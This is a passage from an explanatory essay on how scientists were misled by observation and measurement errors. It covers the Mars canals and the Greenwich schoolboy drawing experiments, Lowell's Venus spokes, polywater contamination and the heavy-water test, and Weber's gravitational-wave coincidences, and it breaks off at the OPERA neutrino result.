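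The boys therefore knew neither what was on the drawing nor what the experimenters expected. Evans and Maunder describe no such precaution for whoever counted the canals. Still, they had made the drawings themselves, so they knew the right answer in each trial. The experiment also measured the boys' eyesight. They could usually see a single black dot more than about 40 arcseconds wide, but two neighbouring points had to be about three times that distance apart for the boys to see them as separate.

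For the largest set of trials, Evans and Maunder copied the dark areas from one of Schiaparelli's drawings but replaced his canals with small irregular marks, placed at random, and a few winding lines like rivers. The boys, some of whom sketched twice from different seats, drew 147 canals in 55 sketches.

| Distance from drawing (feet) | Sketches | Canals drawn | Canals per sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
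| 15 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 17 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
| 19 | 5 | 16 | 3.20 |
| 23 | 9 | 36 | 4.00 |
| 25½ | 3 | 15 | 5.00 |
| 28½ | 8 | 21 | 2.63 |
| 33½ | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 37½ | 11 | 14 | 1.27 |

The nearest boys could begin to see the marks as they were, and most of those furthest away saw little of them. Canals were most common at distances in between, just beyond where the marks were distinct. The peak of 5.00 comes from only three sketches, but the same rise and fall appears when they are excluded.

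Whether the boys drew canals also depended on what the drawing contained. In one trial, the experimenters copied a drawing of Lowell's with his oases and only three short, faint canals. All twenty boys added canals that were not there, mostly by joining up the oases. In another, the drawing showed the planet's large dark features without fine detail between them, and none of the nineteen boys drew a canal. This served as a blank test of Maunder's explanation, because the canals disappeared along with the small marks, and it also counted against the idea that outlines alone were enough. Green's explanation had better support, because where the drawing had a patch of light grey, half of the nearer boys drew a canal and only 15 per cent shaded the patch.

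The boys who copied the main features most faithfully generally also drew the most canals. Practice made the error more likely too. When seven boys moved from the middle rows to the back, they saw many more canals than the boys who had sat there before them, and one added a canal that he had not drawn from closer up. This may partly explain why trained astronomers saw so many canals, since someone who has learned to see faint detail is also more likely to see the false lines it produces.

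The boys agreed more closely about the canals than about the broad features that were actually on the drawing. Three of them, sitting at two different distances, drew the same short canal, which was not on Schiaparelli's maps. Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after the boy who first drew it. They also counted twelve canals in the boys' copies that matched canals on recognised charts of Mars. This match is less surprising because Evans and Maunder had drawn some of the original's river-like lines running into the bays where Schiaparelli's canals began.

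Agreement between people working independently had been one of the best arguments for the canals. The Edinburgh Review's writer found it almost impossible to believe that the map was wrong, because different people working independently from the Flagstaff drawings had produced largely the same one. But the Greenwich boys had not conferred either, and they all made the same mistake because they had similar eyes and were looking at the same unresolved detail.

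### Would real lines have been obvious?

Evans and Maunder also tested what would happen if the lines were real. They drew Lowell's canals without the oases and showed the drawing to eleven boys, some 37½ feet away. Ten drew the canals strongly and without hesitation, and the eleventh drew a general shading over the area. The eye can detect a long line far narrower than the smallest visible dot. Evans and Maunder argued that if Mars had the lines on Schiaparelli's and Lowell's charts, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy.

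This is a good argument against canals as dark and continuous as those on the charts, but a weaker one against faint canals. The boys looked at pencil lines on still paper, and Evans and Maunder did not say how dark the lines were. A fainter line might be visible through moving air only from the best sites, and Lowell claimed that Flagstaff was such a site.

More fundamentally, the experiments showed that people could see canals where there were none, but not that this was happening with Mars. The experimenters had chosen the small marks, and nobody yet knew whether Mars had similar ones. The scale was realistic enough, since at 25½ feet the drawing looked about as large as Mars does when magnified 175 times, but the boys had no telescope and had not spent years observing.

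Lowell tested how thin a wire he could see and concluded that a careful observer could tell a false line from a real one, because the false line lacked "the sense of reality". This left the observer to judge his own errors. But the boys, who were told to draw only what they were certain of, still drew canals.

### Douglass and the artificial planets

Andrew Ellicott Douglass, an astronomer at Lowell's own observatory, had already run tests that answered some of these objections. He had assessed possible observatory sites in Arizona before Lowell chose Flagstaff, and had drawn many canals himself. He began to have doubts when he noticed that double canals, one of Schiaparelli's strangest discoveries, appeared more often when the air was unsteady. By 1898 he was observing artificial planets whose markings he knew, and he found that most of the detail observers recorded on them was not there.

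Sheehan reports that after about a year Lowell ordered Douglass to stop the experiments because they cast doubt on some of the observatory's publications, though Lowell later relented. When Lowell returned to Flagstaff in 1901 after a long illness, he tried sketching one of the artificial planets through the telescope and drew a double line where there was a shaded area. This was only one sketch, but it tested the most important observer against a known answer. Lowell dismissed Douglass that July, after seeing a letter in which Douglass complained that Lowell hunted for facts to support his speculations. Douglass's drawings of Mars, which had been full of canals, showed none after he changed his mind.

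Douglass (1907), in *Is Mars Inhabited?*, explained how the eye might produce the lines. Irregularities in its lens make faint dark rays appear around a small dark spot, just as bright rays appear around a star. The bright background normally hides the dark rays, but a person searching for markings at the limit of vision is more likely to see them "the more care, patience and industry he uses". Douglass also described an experiment that anyone can try with a small ink spot on a blank card. From 6 to 12 feet away, the spot appears to have a white area around it and then a dark ring. He thought this halo explained the canals that looked double and those that ran parallel to the planet's edge or to large dark markings.

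He had also tested a blank globe, and rays sometimes appeared to spread from near its centre. He gave no counts, so this is hard to compare with the Greenwich results. He believed that some canals were real, irregular markings that only looked like canals. He also thought that the observers' agreement was overrated. Their drawings of the radiating canals often disagreed, which he said was obvious only to someone who had tried to combine many of them into one map.

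### The spokes of Venus

Astronomers now know that thick cloud always hides the surface of Venus. But in the autumn of 1896, Lowell saw dark lines on the planet that radiated from a centre like the spokes of a wheel. He said they were as distinct as the markings on the Moon, named them and published a map. Because the lines seemed not to move, he concluded that Venus always keeps the same side towards the Sun, as Schiaparelli had said of Venus and Mercury.

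Almost nobody outside Flagstaff saw the spokes. At the observatory, Lowell's assistants made out traces of them, but only his secretary, Wrexie Leonard, drew them nearly as boldly as he did. Barnard visited in 1898. The air was poor on most nights, but once, when the image was quite steady, he still saw no markings. A man from Flagstaff named Waterbury saw the usual ones.

Lowell's way of using the telescope may explain what he saw. Because Venus is so bright, he narrowed the lens opening to between 1.6 and 3 inches, and he magnified the image 140 times. The width of the beam leaving an eyepiece is the width of the lens opening divided by the magnification, so his beam was only 0.29 to 0.54 mm wide. A beam that narrow casts sharp shadows of small structures inside the eye onto the retina, whereas a wider beam enters from many directions and washes the shadows out. Douglass described this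 effect in June 1897, including a pattern of circles and radial lines like a spider's web, which he thought came from the lens of the eye.

In 2003 Sheehan and Thomas Dobbins proposed that Lowell's telescope had acted like an ophthalmoscope, the instrument doctors use to examine the back of the eye, and that he had been seeing the shadows of the blood vessels in his own retina, which branch out from a single area. People can draw their own retinal blood vessels. Spitschan, Aguirre and Brainard (2015) had an observer who did not know what to expect sketch the pattern she saw in a special flickering light, then photographed her retina to compare the two.

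But there is no photograph of Lowell's retina to compare with his map, and the proposal does not easily explain why Leonard saw the same thing. Her blood vessels would have been arranged differently, although the general pattern is similar in most people. Sheehan also suspects that Lowell's staff saw what a domineering employer expected them to see.

Lowell came to suspect that the spokes he had reported on Venus were an illusion, and he withdrew them in 1902. In March 1903, Vesto Slipher measured the planet's light with a spectrograph, which can show how fast a planet is turning. He found no sign of a short rotation period, such as 24 hours. Lowell announced that this completely confirmed his visual work. The result fitted his theory of the planet, but it was not evidence that anyone could see spokes on it.

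### A larger telescope

Eugène Antoniadi, a Greek astronomer who worked in France, had drawn canals on his own maps and, according to David Darling, still maintained in 1903 that they were an "incontestable reality". On 20 September 1909, in exceptionally calm air, he looked at Mars through the 33-inch telescope at Meudon. *E. M. Antoniadi* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how he saw a mass of irregular detail, "all held steadily", and too much to draw completely. One dark area was spotted like a leopard's skin. He memorised the planet region by region and then drew it at a table.

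Antoniadi could also explain what he and others had seen before. In a passage that the bookseller Ptak reproduces, he wrote that someone who watches Mars for hours with a medium-sized telescope may glimpse straight lines for about a quarter of a second. A large telescope, he wrote, steadily shows a winding, knotted band or the ragged edge of a shaded area in their place. Much the same kinds of marking had been drawn as canals in the Greenwich classroom. Antoniadi's drawing was still one person's account, but it provided evidence that Mars itself had such detail, which Evans and Maunder had lacked.

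Lowell replied that Antoniadi should have stopped down his lens to match the size of the air pockets overhead. Because he hadn't, Lowell argued, an imperceptible blurring had broken up continuous lines into patches. Neither man persuaded the other. Lowell's advice had some basis, since unsteady air can distort the image in a large telescope. But blurring usually runs separate patches together, and it is hard to see how it could produce fine detail that stayed still. Stopping down the larger lens would also have given up its main advantage.

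### The camera and the spacecraft

Lowell had hoped that photography would settle the matter. In *First photographs of the canals of Mars*, he wrote that he had long wanted the canals to "write their own record" as objective proof for the world. Lampland built a camera for the 24-inch telescope, and in 1905 he took photographs that appeared to record some of the canals, work for which the Royal Photographic Society gave him a medal.

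Skeptics of the canals had photographs too, including those Barnard took in 1909 with the 40-inch telescope at Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin. Drew Ex Machina's *The Best Images of Mars 1909* (2020) says astronomers considered his pictures the best yet taken, and presents them as an unambiguous record, free from the interpretation in a drawing. But photographs of Mars at the time were small and blurred, so someone still had to decide whether they contained a line. At Flagstaff the exposure lasted about two seconds, during which the air kept moving the image, while an observer at the eyepiece could pick out the steadiest instant. The grain of the plate hid more detail.

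James Edson, who worked in the Flagstaff darkroom some years after Lowell's death, measured the canal-like markings on the observatory's photographs. They were narrower than the finest detail the images could reliably show. Lowell had drawn the canals smooth and even, but the markings varied in darkness along their length, and the ground on one side tended to be darker than on the other. Edson's measurements fit Maunder's idea of unresolved detail and Green's idea of boundaries better than they fit Lowell's canals. He recalled that his findings were at odds with the prevailing view at the observatory.

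Earl Slipher, Vesto's younger brother, photographed Mars for more than fifty years and defended the canals until he died. His drawings were almost indistinguishable from Lowell's. A map of Mars he prepared for the US Air Force in the late 1950s is covered in canals. Sheehan notes that Slipher's 1962 book, *Mars: The Photographic Story*, included Lowell's canal-covered map from 1905. In the book, Slipher also repeated, nearly word for word, Lowell's 1916 claim that astronomers had found nothing on Mars that his theory could not explain.

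Slipher died in August 1964. In July 1965, 71 years after Maunder published his explanation, the American spacecraft Mariner 4 flew past Mars and sent back the first close pictures of it. American Heritage's *Life on Mars Almost Certain* describes the surface in them as barren and cratered, with no canals. The pictures covered only about 1 per cent of the planet, so they could not by themselves rule out canals elsewhere, but they were close enough to show the ground without an observer having to guess at the limit of vision.

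## How did contaminated water pass for a new form of water?

In the 1960s, chemists in Moscow condensed pure water vapour in very fine tubes and got a liquid that was denser and thicker than water and did not freeze at 0°C. It was ordinary water with impurities in it, but they concluded that it was a new form of water, which later became famous as polywater. Unlike N-rays and the canals of Mars, which had depended on what observers could barely see, polywater was a real liquid that laboratories in several countries produced, and the strongest evidence for it came from a spectrometer, which draws its own chart.

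### Liquid in a hair-thin tube

Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in Kostroma, north-east of Moscow, was studying liquids sealed in narrow glass tubes called capillaries. *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* (Penny, 1990) describes tubes about 0.003 mm wide in which a second column of liquid, about 1.5 mm long, appeared above the first over a month. The new liquid was denser than the liquid it came from. Fedyakin published this in 1962, and Boris Deryagin, who ran a well-known laboratory at the Institute of Physical Chemistry in Moscow, took up the work.

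Rousseau (1992) describes the usual method in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*. The experimenter puts freshly drawn capillaries in a chamber and keeps the water vapour slightly below saturation, so that ordinary water should not condense. After a few days, liquid appears in some of the tubes anyway. Once the ordinary water in it is left to evaporate, a thick liquid remains.

Water condenses slightly more readily in a narrow tube because its surface there is curved. In a tube 0.003 mm wide, however, the curvature lowers the vapour pressure needed for condensation by less than 0.1 per cent, and Deryagin's liquids formed at up to 7 per cent below saturation. Dissolved matter can lower it much more, which is why table salt turns damp on a humid day. The method therefore favoured contamination in two ways. A tube with a speck of salt in it would fill while a clean one stayed empty, and evaporation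 then concentrated whatever the water had dissolved. *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972) describes careful attempts at a Canadian government laboratory in which at most 15 per cent of the tubes in any run contained liquid.

Deryagin's group measured the properties they could observe through a microscope. By Penny's account, the liquid froze at about −30°C, boiled at 250°C, was 15 times as viscous as water and was 10 to 20 per cent denser. Rousseau gives a freezing point of −50°C and a boiling point of 300°C, and other reports put the density as high as 1.4 times that of water. A pure substance has one freezing point and one density at a given temperature. The proponents explained the variation by saying each sample was a solution of the new water in ordinary water. That would account for it, but so would a solution of any other substance in water.

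None of these measurements could show what the liquid was made of, and there was very little of it to analyse. A column 1.5 mm long in a tube 0.003 mm wide weighs about 10 nanograms. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* estimated that the supply from all the world's laboratories would hardly fill a vodka glass.

### A spectrum that matched no known substance

Atoms joined by a chemical bond vibrate as if a spring connected them, and they absorb infrared light at the frequency of that vibration. An infrared spectrometer shines light of many frequencies through a sample and records how much the sample absorbs at each. The peaks in absorption, called bands, indicate which kinds of bond are present. Chemists give the position of a band in waves per centimetre (cm⁻¹). Ordinary water absorbs strongly around 3,400 cm⁻¹, where its oxygen-hydrogen bonds stretch, and less strongly near 1,640 cm⁻¹, where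 the molecule bends.

Ellis Lippincott, an expert on such spectra at the University of Maryland, worked with Robert Stromberg of the US National Bureau of Standards, who had learned to grow the liquid. In June 1969 they and two colleagues reported in *Science* that the liquid's main bands lay at 1,595, 1,410 and 1,360 cm⁻¹, with little of the usual absorption from oxygen–hydrogen bonds. According to Slate, they compared the spectrum with those of roughly 100,000 substances and found no match. Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* reports that their chemical tests found no significant silicon and only traces of sodium.

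The bands did resemble those of certain compounds, such as potassium hydrogen fluoride, in which a hydrogen atom sits midway between two other atoms and binds tightly to both. Lippincott's team proposed that hydrogen joined the oxygen atoms of polywater in the same way, forming sheets of hexagons or branching chains. They estimated the strength of these bonds at 60 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 for the weak bonds that ordinarily hold water molecules together. The oxygen atoms would be 0.23 nanometres apart instead of 0.28. The name polywater comes from "polymer", a large molecule built from repeated small ones.

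This reasoning did not rule out a mixture, whose spectrum combines the bands of all its ingredients and so need not match that of any single substance in a library, however large. The team calculated the liquid's density, 1.39, from how strongly it bent light, assuming that its molecules bent light as much as ordinary water molecules do. The calculation therefore took for granted that the sample was water. The chemical tests were better evidence, but finding no impurities means little unless the method can detect a known impurity in a sample that small.

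Battelle, an Ohio research laboratory, had earlier supported polywater, but its report *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (1972) explained most of the spectrum as that of a mixture. It attributed absorption between 1,040 and 1,090 cm⁻¹ to silicates and between 1,120 and 1,140 to sulphates. Bands just above 1,400 fitted carbonates, and those near 1,360 fitted nitrates. The band near 1,600 was harder to explain, though a compound the laboratory made from sodium bicarbonate and methanol absorbed strongly at about 1,620.

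"The data was right, but our interpretation was wrong," Stromberg told Slate decades later. That is fair of the infrared spectrum, because the instrument measured the sample correctly and the artefact came from how the sample was prepared. It is less true of the team's Raman spectra, which show how molecules change the frequency of laser light as they scatter it. The team took these spectra with the liquid still inside the tubes. Lippincott and other colleagues assigned a very strong band near 620 cm⁻¹ to the new water, but Rousseau and the physicist Sergio Porto attributed it to the quartz of the tube.

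### Why was there any ordinary water left?

A pure liquid that condenses from vapour too thin to form ordinary water must be more stable than ordinary water. Deryagin accepted that polywater was more stable. If so, contact with polywater should gradually convert other water. In 1969 the physicist F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* that a sample that escaped from a laboratory might transform the oceans, and called polywater the most dangerous material on Earth. Other scientists, including Stromberg, argued that polywater could not be more stable, because it would have formed in the fine cracks in rock and soil and spread long ago.

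Polywater was supposed to form on silica, the main ingredient of sand. The chemist Joel Hildebrand pointed out in 1970 that water and silica had been in contact for millions of years, which made it hard to understand why any ordinary water remained. A change to a more stable form can be extremely slow, as when diamond turns to graphite, and it may need a special surface to start it. Polywater was therefore still possible, because freshly drawn tubes might have had some rare feature that started the change, but its proponents had to say what that feature was.

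A more specific clue against the polymer theory was published four years before Lippincott proposed it. In 1965 Deryagin and his colleagues reported that acetone, the solvent in nail-polish remover, also formed an anomalous liquid in their capillaries, as did methanol and acetic acid. The hydrogen atoms in acetone are all attached to carbon, so it cannot form the chains of oxygen and hydrogen in Lippincott's theory. If acetone and water behaved strangely for the same reason, that reason could not be a polymer of water. Manning and colleagues suggest that the glass surface helped acetone react with itself to form a new compound, and they note that nobody had analysed the liquids to rule out impurities.

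Calculations of molecular structure helped less. Early in 1970, Leland Allen and Peter Kollman calculated that a polymer of water would be stable, but they retracted the result in 1971. Manning and colleagues show how such a calculation can mislead. They found that joining the molecules in Lippincott's six-molecule ring released about 157 kilocalories per mole. But that figure was for molecules whose bonds were already stretched to fit the ring, and the stretching takes about 30 kilocalories per mole for each molecule. The polywater ring was less stable than a ring of six ordinary water molecules by about 70 kilocalories per mole.

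### Quartz, distillation and clean samples

Critics suspected from the start that the tubes were dissolving into the water. This had happened in the 1740s to two brothers who thought they had turned water into earth, and Antoine Lavoisier later proved that they had made a solution of glass. Deryagin replied to his critics that his tubes were quartz and that only about 0.02 per cent of quartz dissolves in water, far too little to change its properties so much.

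There were several answers to Deryagin's objection that quartz has low solubility. Drawing a tube disorders its surface, which makes material easier to wash out, and some researchers argued that water in very narrow spaces dissolves far more than water in bulk. Low solubility also doesn't rule out salts, grease or anything else that reached the tube from outside. Even so, Deryagin had identified a real difficulty for those who blamed silica. Penny reports that, according to Felix Franks's 1981 history of the affair, nobody had yet explained where all the silica came from.

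Deryagin's other main argument was that polywater survived distillation. When water evaporates, it normally leaves dissolved salts behind, so a contaminated sample should come out clean. However, some compounds of silicon and boron also evaporate, and researchers had already shown that tiny silica particles suspended in water could distil with it. Deryagin also reported that polywater became ordinary water when its vapour passed through a zone heated to 700°C, which he took to mean that its molecules had broken up. But contaminated water would also come out as ordinary water if the heat destroyed the impurity or left it stuck to the wall.

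Deryagin had a weaker answer to direct analysis of his samples. V. L. Talrose, a chemist at another institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, examined 25 of them and found lipids and phospholipids, fatty substances that occur in living tissue, in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater. Penny dates this work to 1968, the year before Lippincott's paper, but it appeared in a little-known Russian journal. Deryagin maintained that only those 25 samples were contaminated.

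Rousseau was at first enthusiastic about polywater. He and Porto made some at the University of Southern California, but when they aimed a laser at it to get a Raman spectrum, it turned into a black char. Water contains no carbon, so it cannot char. At Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, with help from analytical chemists, Rousseau found that some samples were up to 60 per cent sodium, 15 per cent chlorine and 15 per cent sulphate. He and Porto published their analysis in *Science* in March 1970. Polywater's proponents accepted that his samples were contaminated but said their own were clean.

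### The heavy-water test

Rousseau needed a test that the proponents could not dismiss with this reply. They said the infrared spectrum itself proved polywater was a new form of water, so he asked whether the bands came from hydrogen at all. Heavy water contains deuterium in place of hydrogen. Deuterium forms the same bonds, but its atoms are twice as heavy, so they vibrate more slowly.

For two atoms joined by a spring, the vibration frequency is proportional to √(k/μ), where k is the stiffness of the bond and μ, the reduced mass, is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. Oxygen has a mass of 16, hydrogen 1 and deuterium 2, so μ is 16/17, or 0.94, for oxygen and hydrogen, and 32/18, or 1.78, for oxygen and deuterium. Replacing hydrogen with deuterium does not change the stiffness, so each band should move to √(0.94/1.78), or about 73 per cent, of its former frequency. The ratio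 is nearly the same for a hydrogen atom held midway between two oxygens, as in Lippincott's model.

| Band in ordinary polywater (cm⁻¹) | Expected with deuterium (cm⁻¹) | Observed by Rousseau |
|---|---|---|
| 1,595 | about 1,160 | no shift |
| 1,410 | about 1,025 | no shift |
| 1,360 | about 990 | no shift |

Rousseau found that polywater made from heavy water had the same spectrum as polywater made from ordinary water. Tyco Laboratories in Massachusetts, which was trying to produce polywater in quantity, found the same. The bands therefore did not come from the hydrogen in the water, because replacing it with deuterium would have shifted them by several hundred cm⁻¹, which would have been obvious.

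Ordinary water getting into the samples could explain the absence of shifted bands only if it had replaced nearly all the deuterium. Manning and colleagues did find ordinary water in their own heavy-water experiments, because the glass had held on to it and released it. The proponents also couldn't say that Rousseau had failed to make true polywater, because his samples had exactly the spectrum they used to identify it.

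### Sweat, silica and other contaminants

The best-known experiment followed in June 1970, when Rousseau wrung out his T-shirt after a game of handball, dried the sweat to a gummy residue and took its infrared spectrum. The spectrum looked strikingly like polywater's, and he published the comparison in *Science* in January 1971. Robert Davis, a Purdue University chemist who worked with Rousseau, told Time that a cloud of salts and organic matter surrounds everyone and that glass can absorb it, so even careful chemists could contaminate their tubes. Slate concludes that sodium lactate, a salt in sweat, was entirely responsible for polywater.

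Sweat alone is too simple an explanation. The resemblance between the two spectra shows that sweat could produce such bands, but other materials could produce similar ones. Davis also noted that attempts to make polywater in polyethylene tubes always failed. He thought this was because plastic does not trap particles as glass does, but the attempts would also have failed if the impurities dissolved out of the glass, or if a genuine polymer needed silica to form. Battelle's researchers thought sweat was an unlikely source in their own clean conditions, and the analyses found different impurities in different laboratories.

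| Samples | Main impurities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deryagin's 25 samples | Lipids and phospholipids | Rousseau |
| Rousseau's samples | Sodium, chlorine, sulphate | Rousseau |
| Rabideau and Florin's residues | Sodium, boron, oxygen | Manning and colleagues |
| Bascom, Brooks and Worthington's condensates | Silicon, sodium | Manning and colleagues |
| Manning and colleagues' samples | Silicic acid, some sodium | Manning and colleagues |
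| Battelle's residues | Silicates, sulphates, carbonates, nitrates | Battelle |

Some of this variation probably came from the equipment. Pyrex glass, for example, contains boron, while pure quartz does not. "Polywater" referred to whatever non-volatile material a laboratory's tubes, water and handling had left behind.

Lippincott's laboratory found contamination hard to prevent. *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (Lippincott, 1971), a report to the US defence research agency that funded the work, describes an unfamiliar spectrum that kept appearing in samples that had stood for a week or two. The laboratory searched reference spectra and identified the substance as sodium trifluoroacetate. It had used the corresponding acid two years earlier in unrelated work, and enough remained in the building to contaminate samples exposed to the air.

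Manning and colleagues made more polywater to try to determine its composition. They passed water vapour through porous glass with pores about 4 nanometres wide, under a strong lamp, and collected the liquid that came through. When they evaporated one sample completely, the solids left behind made up 0.08 per cent of its original weight. The solids contained silicon and sodium, and their infrared spectrum most closely resembled that of a silica sol, a suspension of fine silica particles in water. They also found peaks at 78, 39 and 26 in a mass spectrometer, which sorts charged fragments by their ratio of mass to charge. Silicic acid has a mass of 78, so it would give these values with one, two or three charges. They concluded that polywater was mainly a solution of silicic acid leached from glass.

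The evidence for silica in their own product is good, although fragments of organic compounds can also give peaks at those masses. It is less certain that their product was the same as everyone else's. A liquid containing 0.1 per cent solids cannot be 40 per cent denser than water, and their samples had the infrared spectrum of normal water before drying. They relied on other people's measurements for the high viscosity. Their study convincingly shows that glass can release silica under such conditions, but not that silica explains Rousseau's samples or Talrose's lipids.

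### Repeating the recipe

Unlike N-rays, polywater could be reproduced in other laboratories. Brian Pethica's group at Unilever in England followed Deryagin's directions and confirmed in 1969 that the liquid expanded unusually when heated, although their spectra showed only normal water. They warned that the liquid might be an impure solution. Stromberg's group, Rousseau and another British laboratory also produced it, and *Popular Science* printed instructions for readers to make their own.

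These replications confirmed that the recipe produced a strange liquid, but they used the same kind of freshly drawn tubes, slow condensation and final evaporation, so they could also repeat the contamination. With this shared error, each success made the claim look stronger without testing whether the liquid was pure.

Two groups had suggested a better test in 1969, which was to reuse the capillaries. Lippincott's team had used each one only once, which made the groups suspect that the glass was releasing something into the water. If it was, the impurities should gradually run out with reuse, whereas a surface that only started a reaction should keep working. Lippincott told Physics Today that fresh tubes had been convenient and that he saw no reason why tubes could not be reused.

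Battelle later came close to this test with what was in effect a blank. Its researchers soaked about 500 Pyrex tubes in liquid water for a week at a time, dried the residue from each washing and repeated the process 15 times, until the residue was too small to weigh. Polywater was supposed to form only from vapour, so the washings should have contained none, yet they gave spectra similar to those of polywater. So did water that had been in contact with crushed glass or glass wool. But the washed tubes still yielded anomalous material in eight successive preparations, and Battelle concluded that the material came partly from the glass and partly from residues in the water itself.

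Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on polywater between 1962 and 1974, excluding the popular press. Only 55 appeared in the first seven years. Another 55 appeared in 1969, when Lippincott's team published, followed by 132 in 1970 and 129 in 1971, before the number fell to 13 in 1973. These totals include both critical and supportive papers, so they measure attention rather than belief. More than half of the publications appeared in 1970 and 1971, while evidence of contamination was coming out.

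### How the proponents changed their minds

Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) recounts a symposium at Lehigh University in June 1970, where Lippincott said his laboratory had a problem with impurities and had struggled to repeat its earlier findings. Stromberg added that new evidence cast serious doubt on the polymer. Deryagin responded to reports of contamination by saying he could not be responsible for other people's bad results.

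Lippincott kept experimenting, and in his August 1971 report he listed six problems with polywater, including the missing deuterium shift and the odd residues from liquids like acetone. His group had also obtained small amounts of "polywater-like" material in 3 of 12 attempts with tubes that had been in contact with liquid water. He thought this made a polymer of water extremely unlikely.

Rousseau later classed polywater as "pathological science", in which researchers lose their objectivity and avoid the experiments that could prove them wrong. That description fits Lippincott poorly, since he publicly doubted his own result within a year and then looked for the contaminants. It fits Deryagin better, though he had given Talrose samples to test.

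Deryagin did not concede until August 1973, when he wrote in *Nature* that impurities had caused the effects. He repeated the conclusion in a book chapter. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reports that his group had used an electron probe, which identifies the elements in a tiny sample, and found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest specimens.

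## Do readings recorded by machines escape these errors?

Readings recorded by machines can also mislead. N-rays and the canals of Mars came from people judging what they could barely see, but polywater's misleading chart was drawn by a spectrometer. Three later cases in physics are stronger evidence. In each, electronic detectors took the readings, computers analysed them, and the physicists gave a figure or a verdict on how unlikely the result was to be due to chance. All three claims failed. Nobody had to judge faint light by eye, but people still had to choose thresholds, measure delays in cables and decide what else could cause a signal.

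### Joseph Weber's coincidences

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that violent events such as the collapse of a star send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. To detect these waves, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung up aluminium cylinders about 1.5 metres long and a metre wide. A passing wave should make the cylinders ring at about 1,660 vibrations a second.

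Heat keeps such a bar trembling constantly, so a jump in one bar means little. Weber therefore ran a second bar at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, 1,000 km away, and looked for moments when both jumped together. In 1969 he reported 17 coincidences, which Physics Today later described as simultaneous to within about 0.4 seconds. In his abstract, reprinted in *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2018), he called the probability that all of them were accidental "incredibly small". He had also looked for other causes. According to Physics Today (1969), an array of seismic instruments showed that earthquakes did not generally register on the bars.

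By 1973 the process was largely automatic. Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973) recorded the signal at each site on magnetic tape every 0.1 seconds, and a computer listed the times at which it crossed a threshold. They counted a coincidence when the same time appeared in both lists. To learn how many coincidences chance would produce, they shifted one list in time against the other and counted again. This was a good blank test, because the shift removes coincidences that have a common cause and leaves those due to noise. With no shift, the group found about seven more coincidences a day than chance would give, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010).

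Weber had some theoretical support at first. The physicist Freeman Dyson had calculated that a supernova would give a far stronger signal than people had expected (Bartusiak, *Bars and Measures*, 2000). But Weber was detecting about a thousand times more than general relativity suggested. For these detections to be real, the sky would have had to be teeming with nearby events on the scale of supernovae, as Lindley puts it in *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*.

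In September 1973 David Douglass, a physicist at the University of Rochester who had built his own bar, wrote to Weber about an error in the Maryland computer program. The program read the tapes in records of 1,000 time bins. If one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last bin of a record, the program paired that crossing with the other bar's next one, whenever it came, and counted a coincidence. Richard Garwin of IBM made the error widely known in a letter to Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. On a four-day tape that Douglass had checked, the error had created nearly all the supposedly real coincidences. Weber replied in the same issue that, after his group corrected the error, the tape still gave eight events per day, and that two other laboratories had made larger errors with the same tape.

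Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. The excess was 2.6 standard deviations above the level expected by chance, and chance alone produces one that large about once in 200 tries. It appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which roughly matched a deliberate one-second offset plus a small error in the Rochester clock. But one laboratory had recorded Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the signals Weber's group had matched were four hours apart, and no wave could have caused both. The group had accidentally run a blank test of its own analysis and still found an effect. This could have been bad luck, and Weber said he had never claimed the result as a detection.

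Garwin's colleague James Levine showed how an analyst could get such an excess from random noise. He generated two streams of random numbers and divided them into 40 segments. In each segment he tried three thresholds for each stream and, of the nine combinations, kept the one with the largest excess of coincidences at zero delay. The total was 258 more than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations (one standard deviation was 42).

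Picking the best of nine combinations gained Levine about one standard deviation in each of the 40 segments. These gains all have the same sign, so they add up to 40 times the gain in one segment. Chance fluctuations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √40, or about 6.3, times that of one segment. Dividing 40 by 6.3 gives an excess of about six standard deviations.

Levine's example, which Garwin called extreme, did not prove that Weber had chosen his thresholds this way. In 1976 Weber's group published its results for a range of thresholds, with excesses from 2.1 to more than 4 standard deviations. Franklin (2010) notes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that no physicist thought this defence worth answering.

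Levine also raised an objection that did not depend on Weber's choices. Weber's electronics responded slowly to a jolt, so any real disturbance of the two bars should have spread its coincidences over several neighbouring 0.1-second bins, as happened in Levine's simulation of the apparatus. Weber's excess lay in a single bin, which made it hard to explain as a real movement of the bars, whatever the cause.

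Meanwhile, other groups had built detectors and seen nothing. *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) reports that a detector at Bell Laboratories, more sensitive than Weber's, recorded no events in three months, and that IBM and Glasgow also had negative results. It adds that by 1975 almost everyone in the field agreed that Weber had not detected gravitational waves. Weber defended his results until he died in 2000.

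### OPERA's early neutrinos

Neutrinos are particles that pass through matter almost without interacting with it. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used to fire a beam of them through the Earth's crust to OPERA, a detector 730 km away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have covered that distance in a vacuum. The result was six standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tries if the team had estimated its errors correctly. *Some light on "Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector"* (2011) gives the excess speed as 7.4 km per second.

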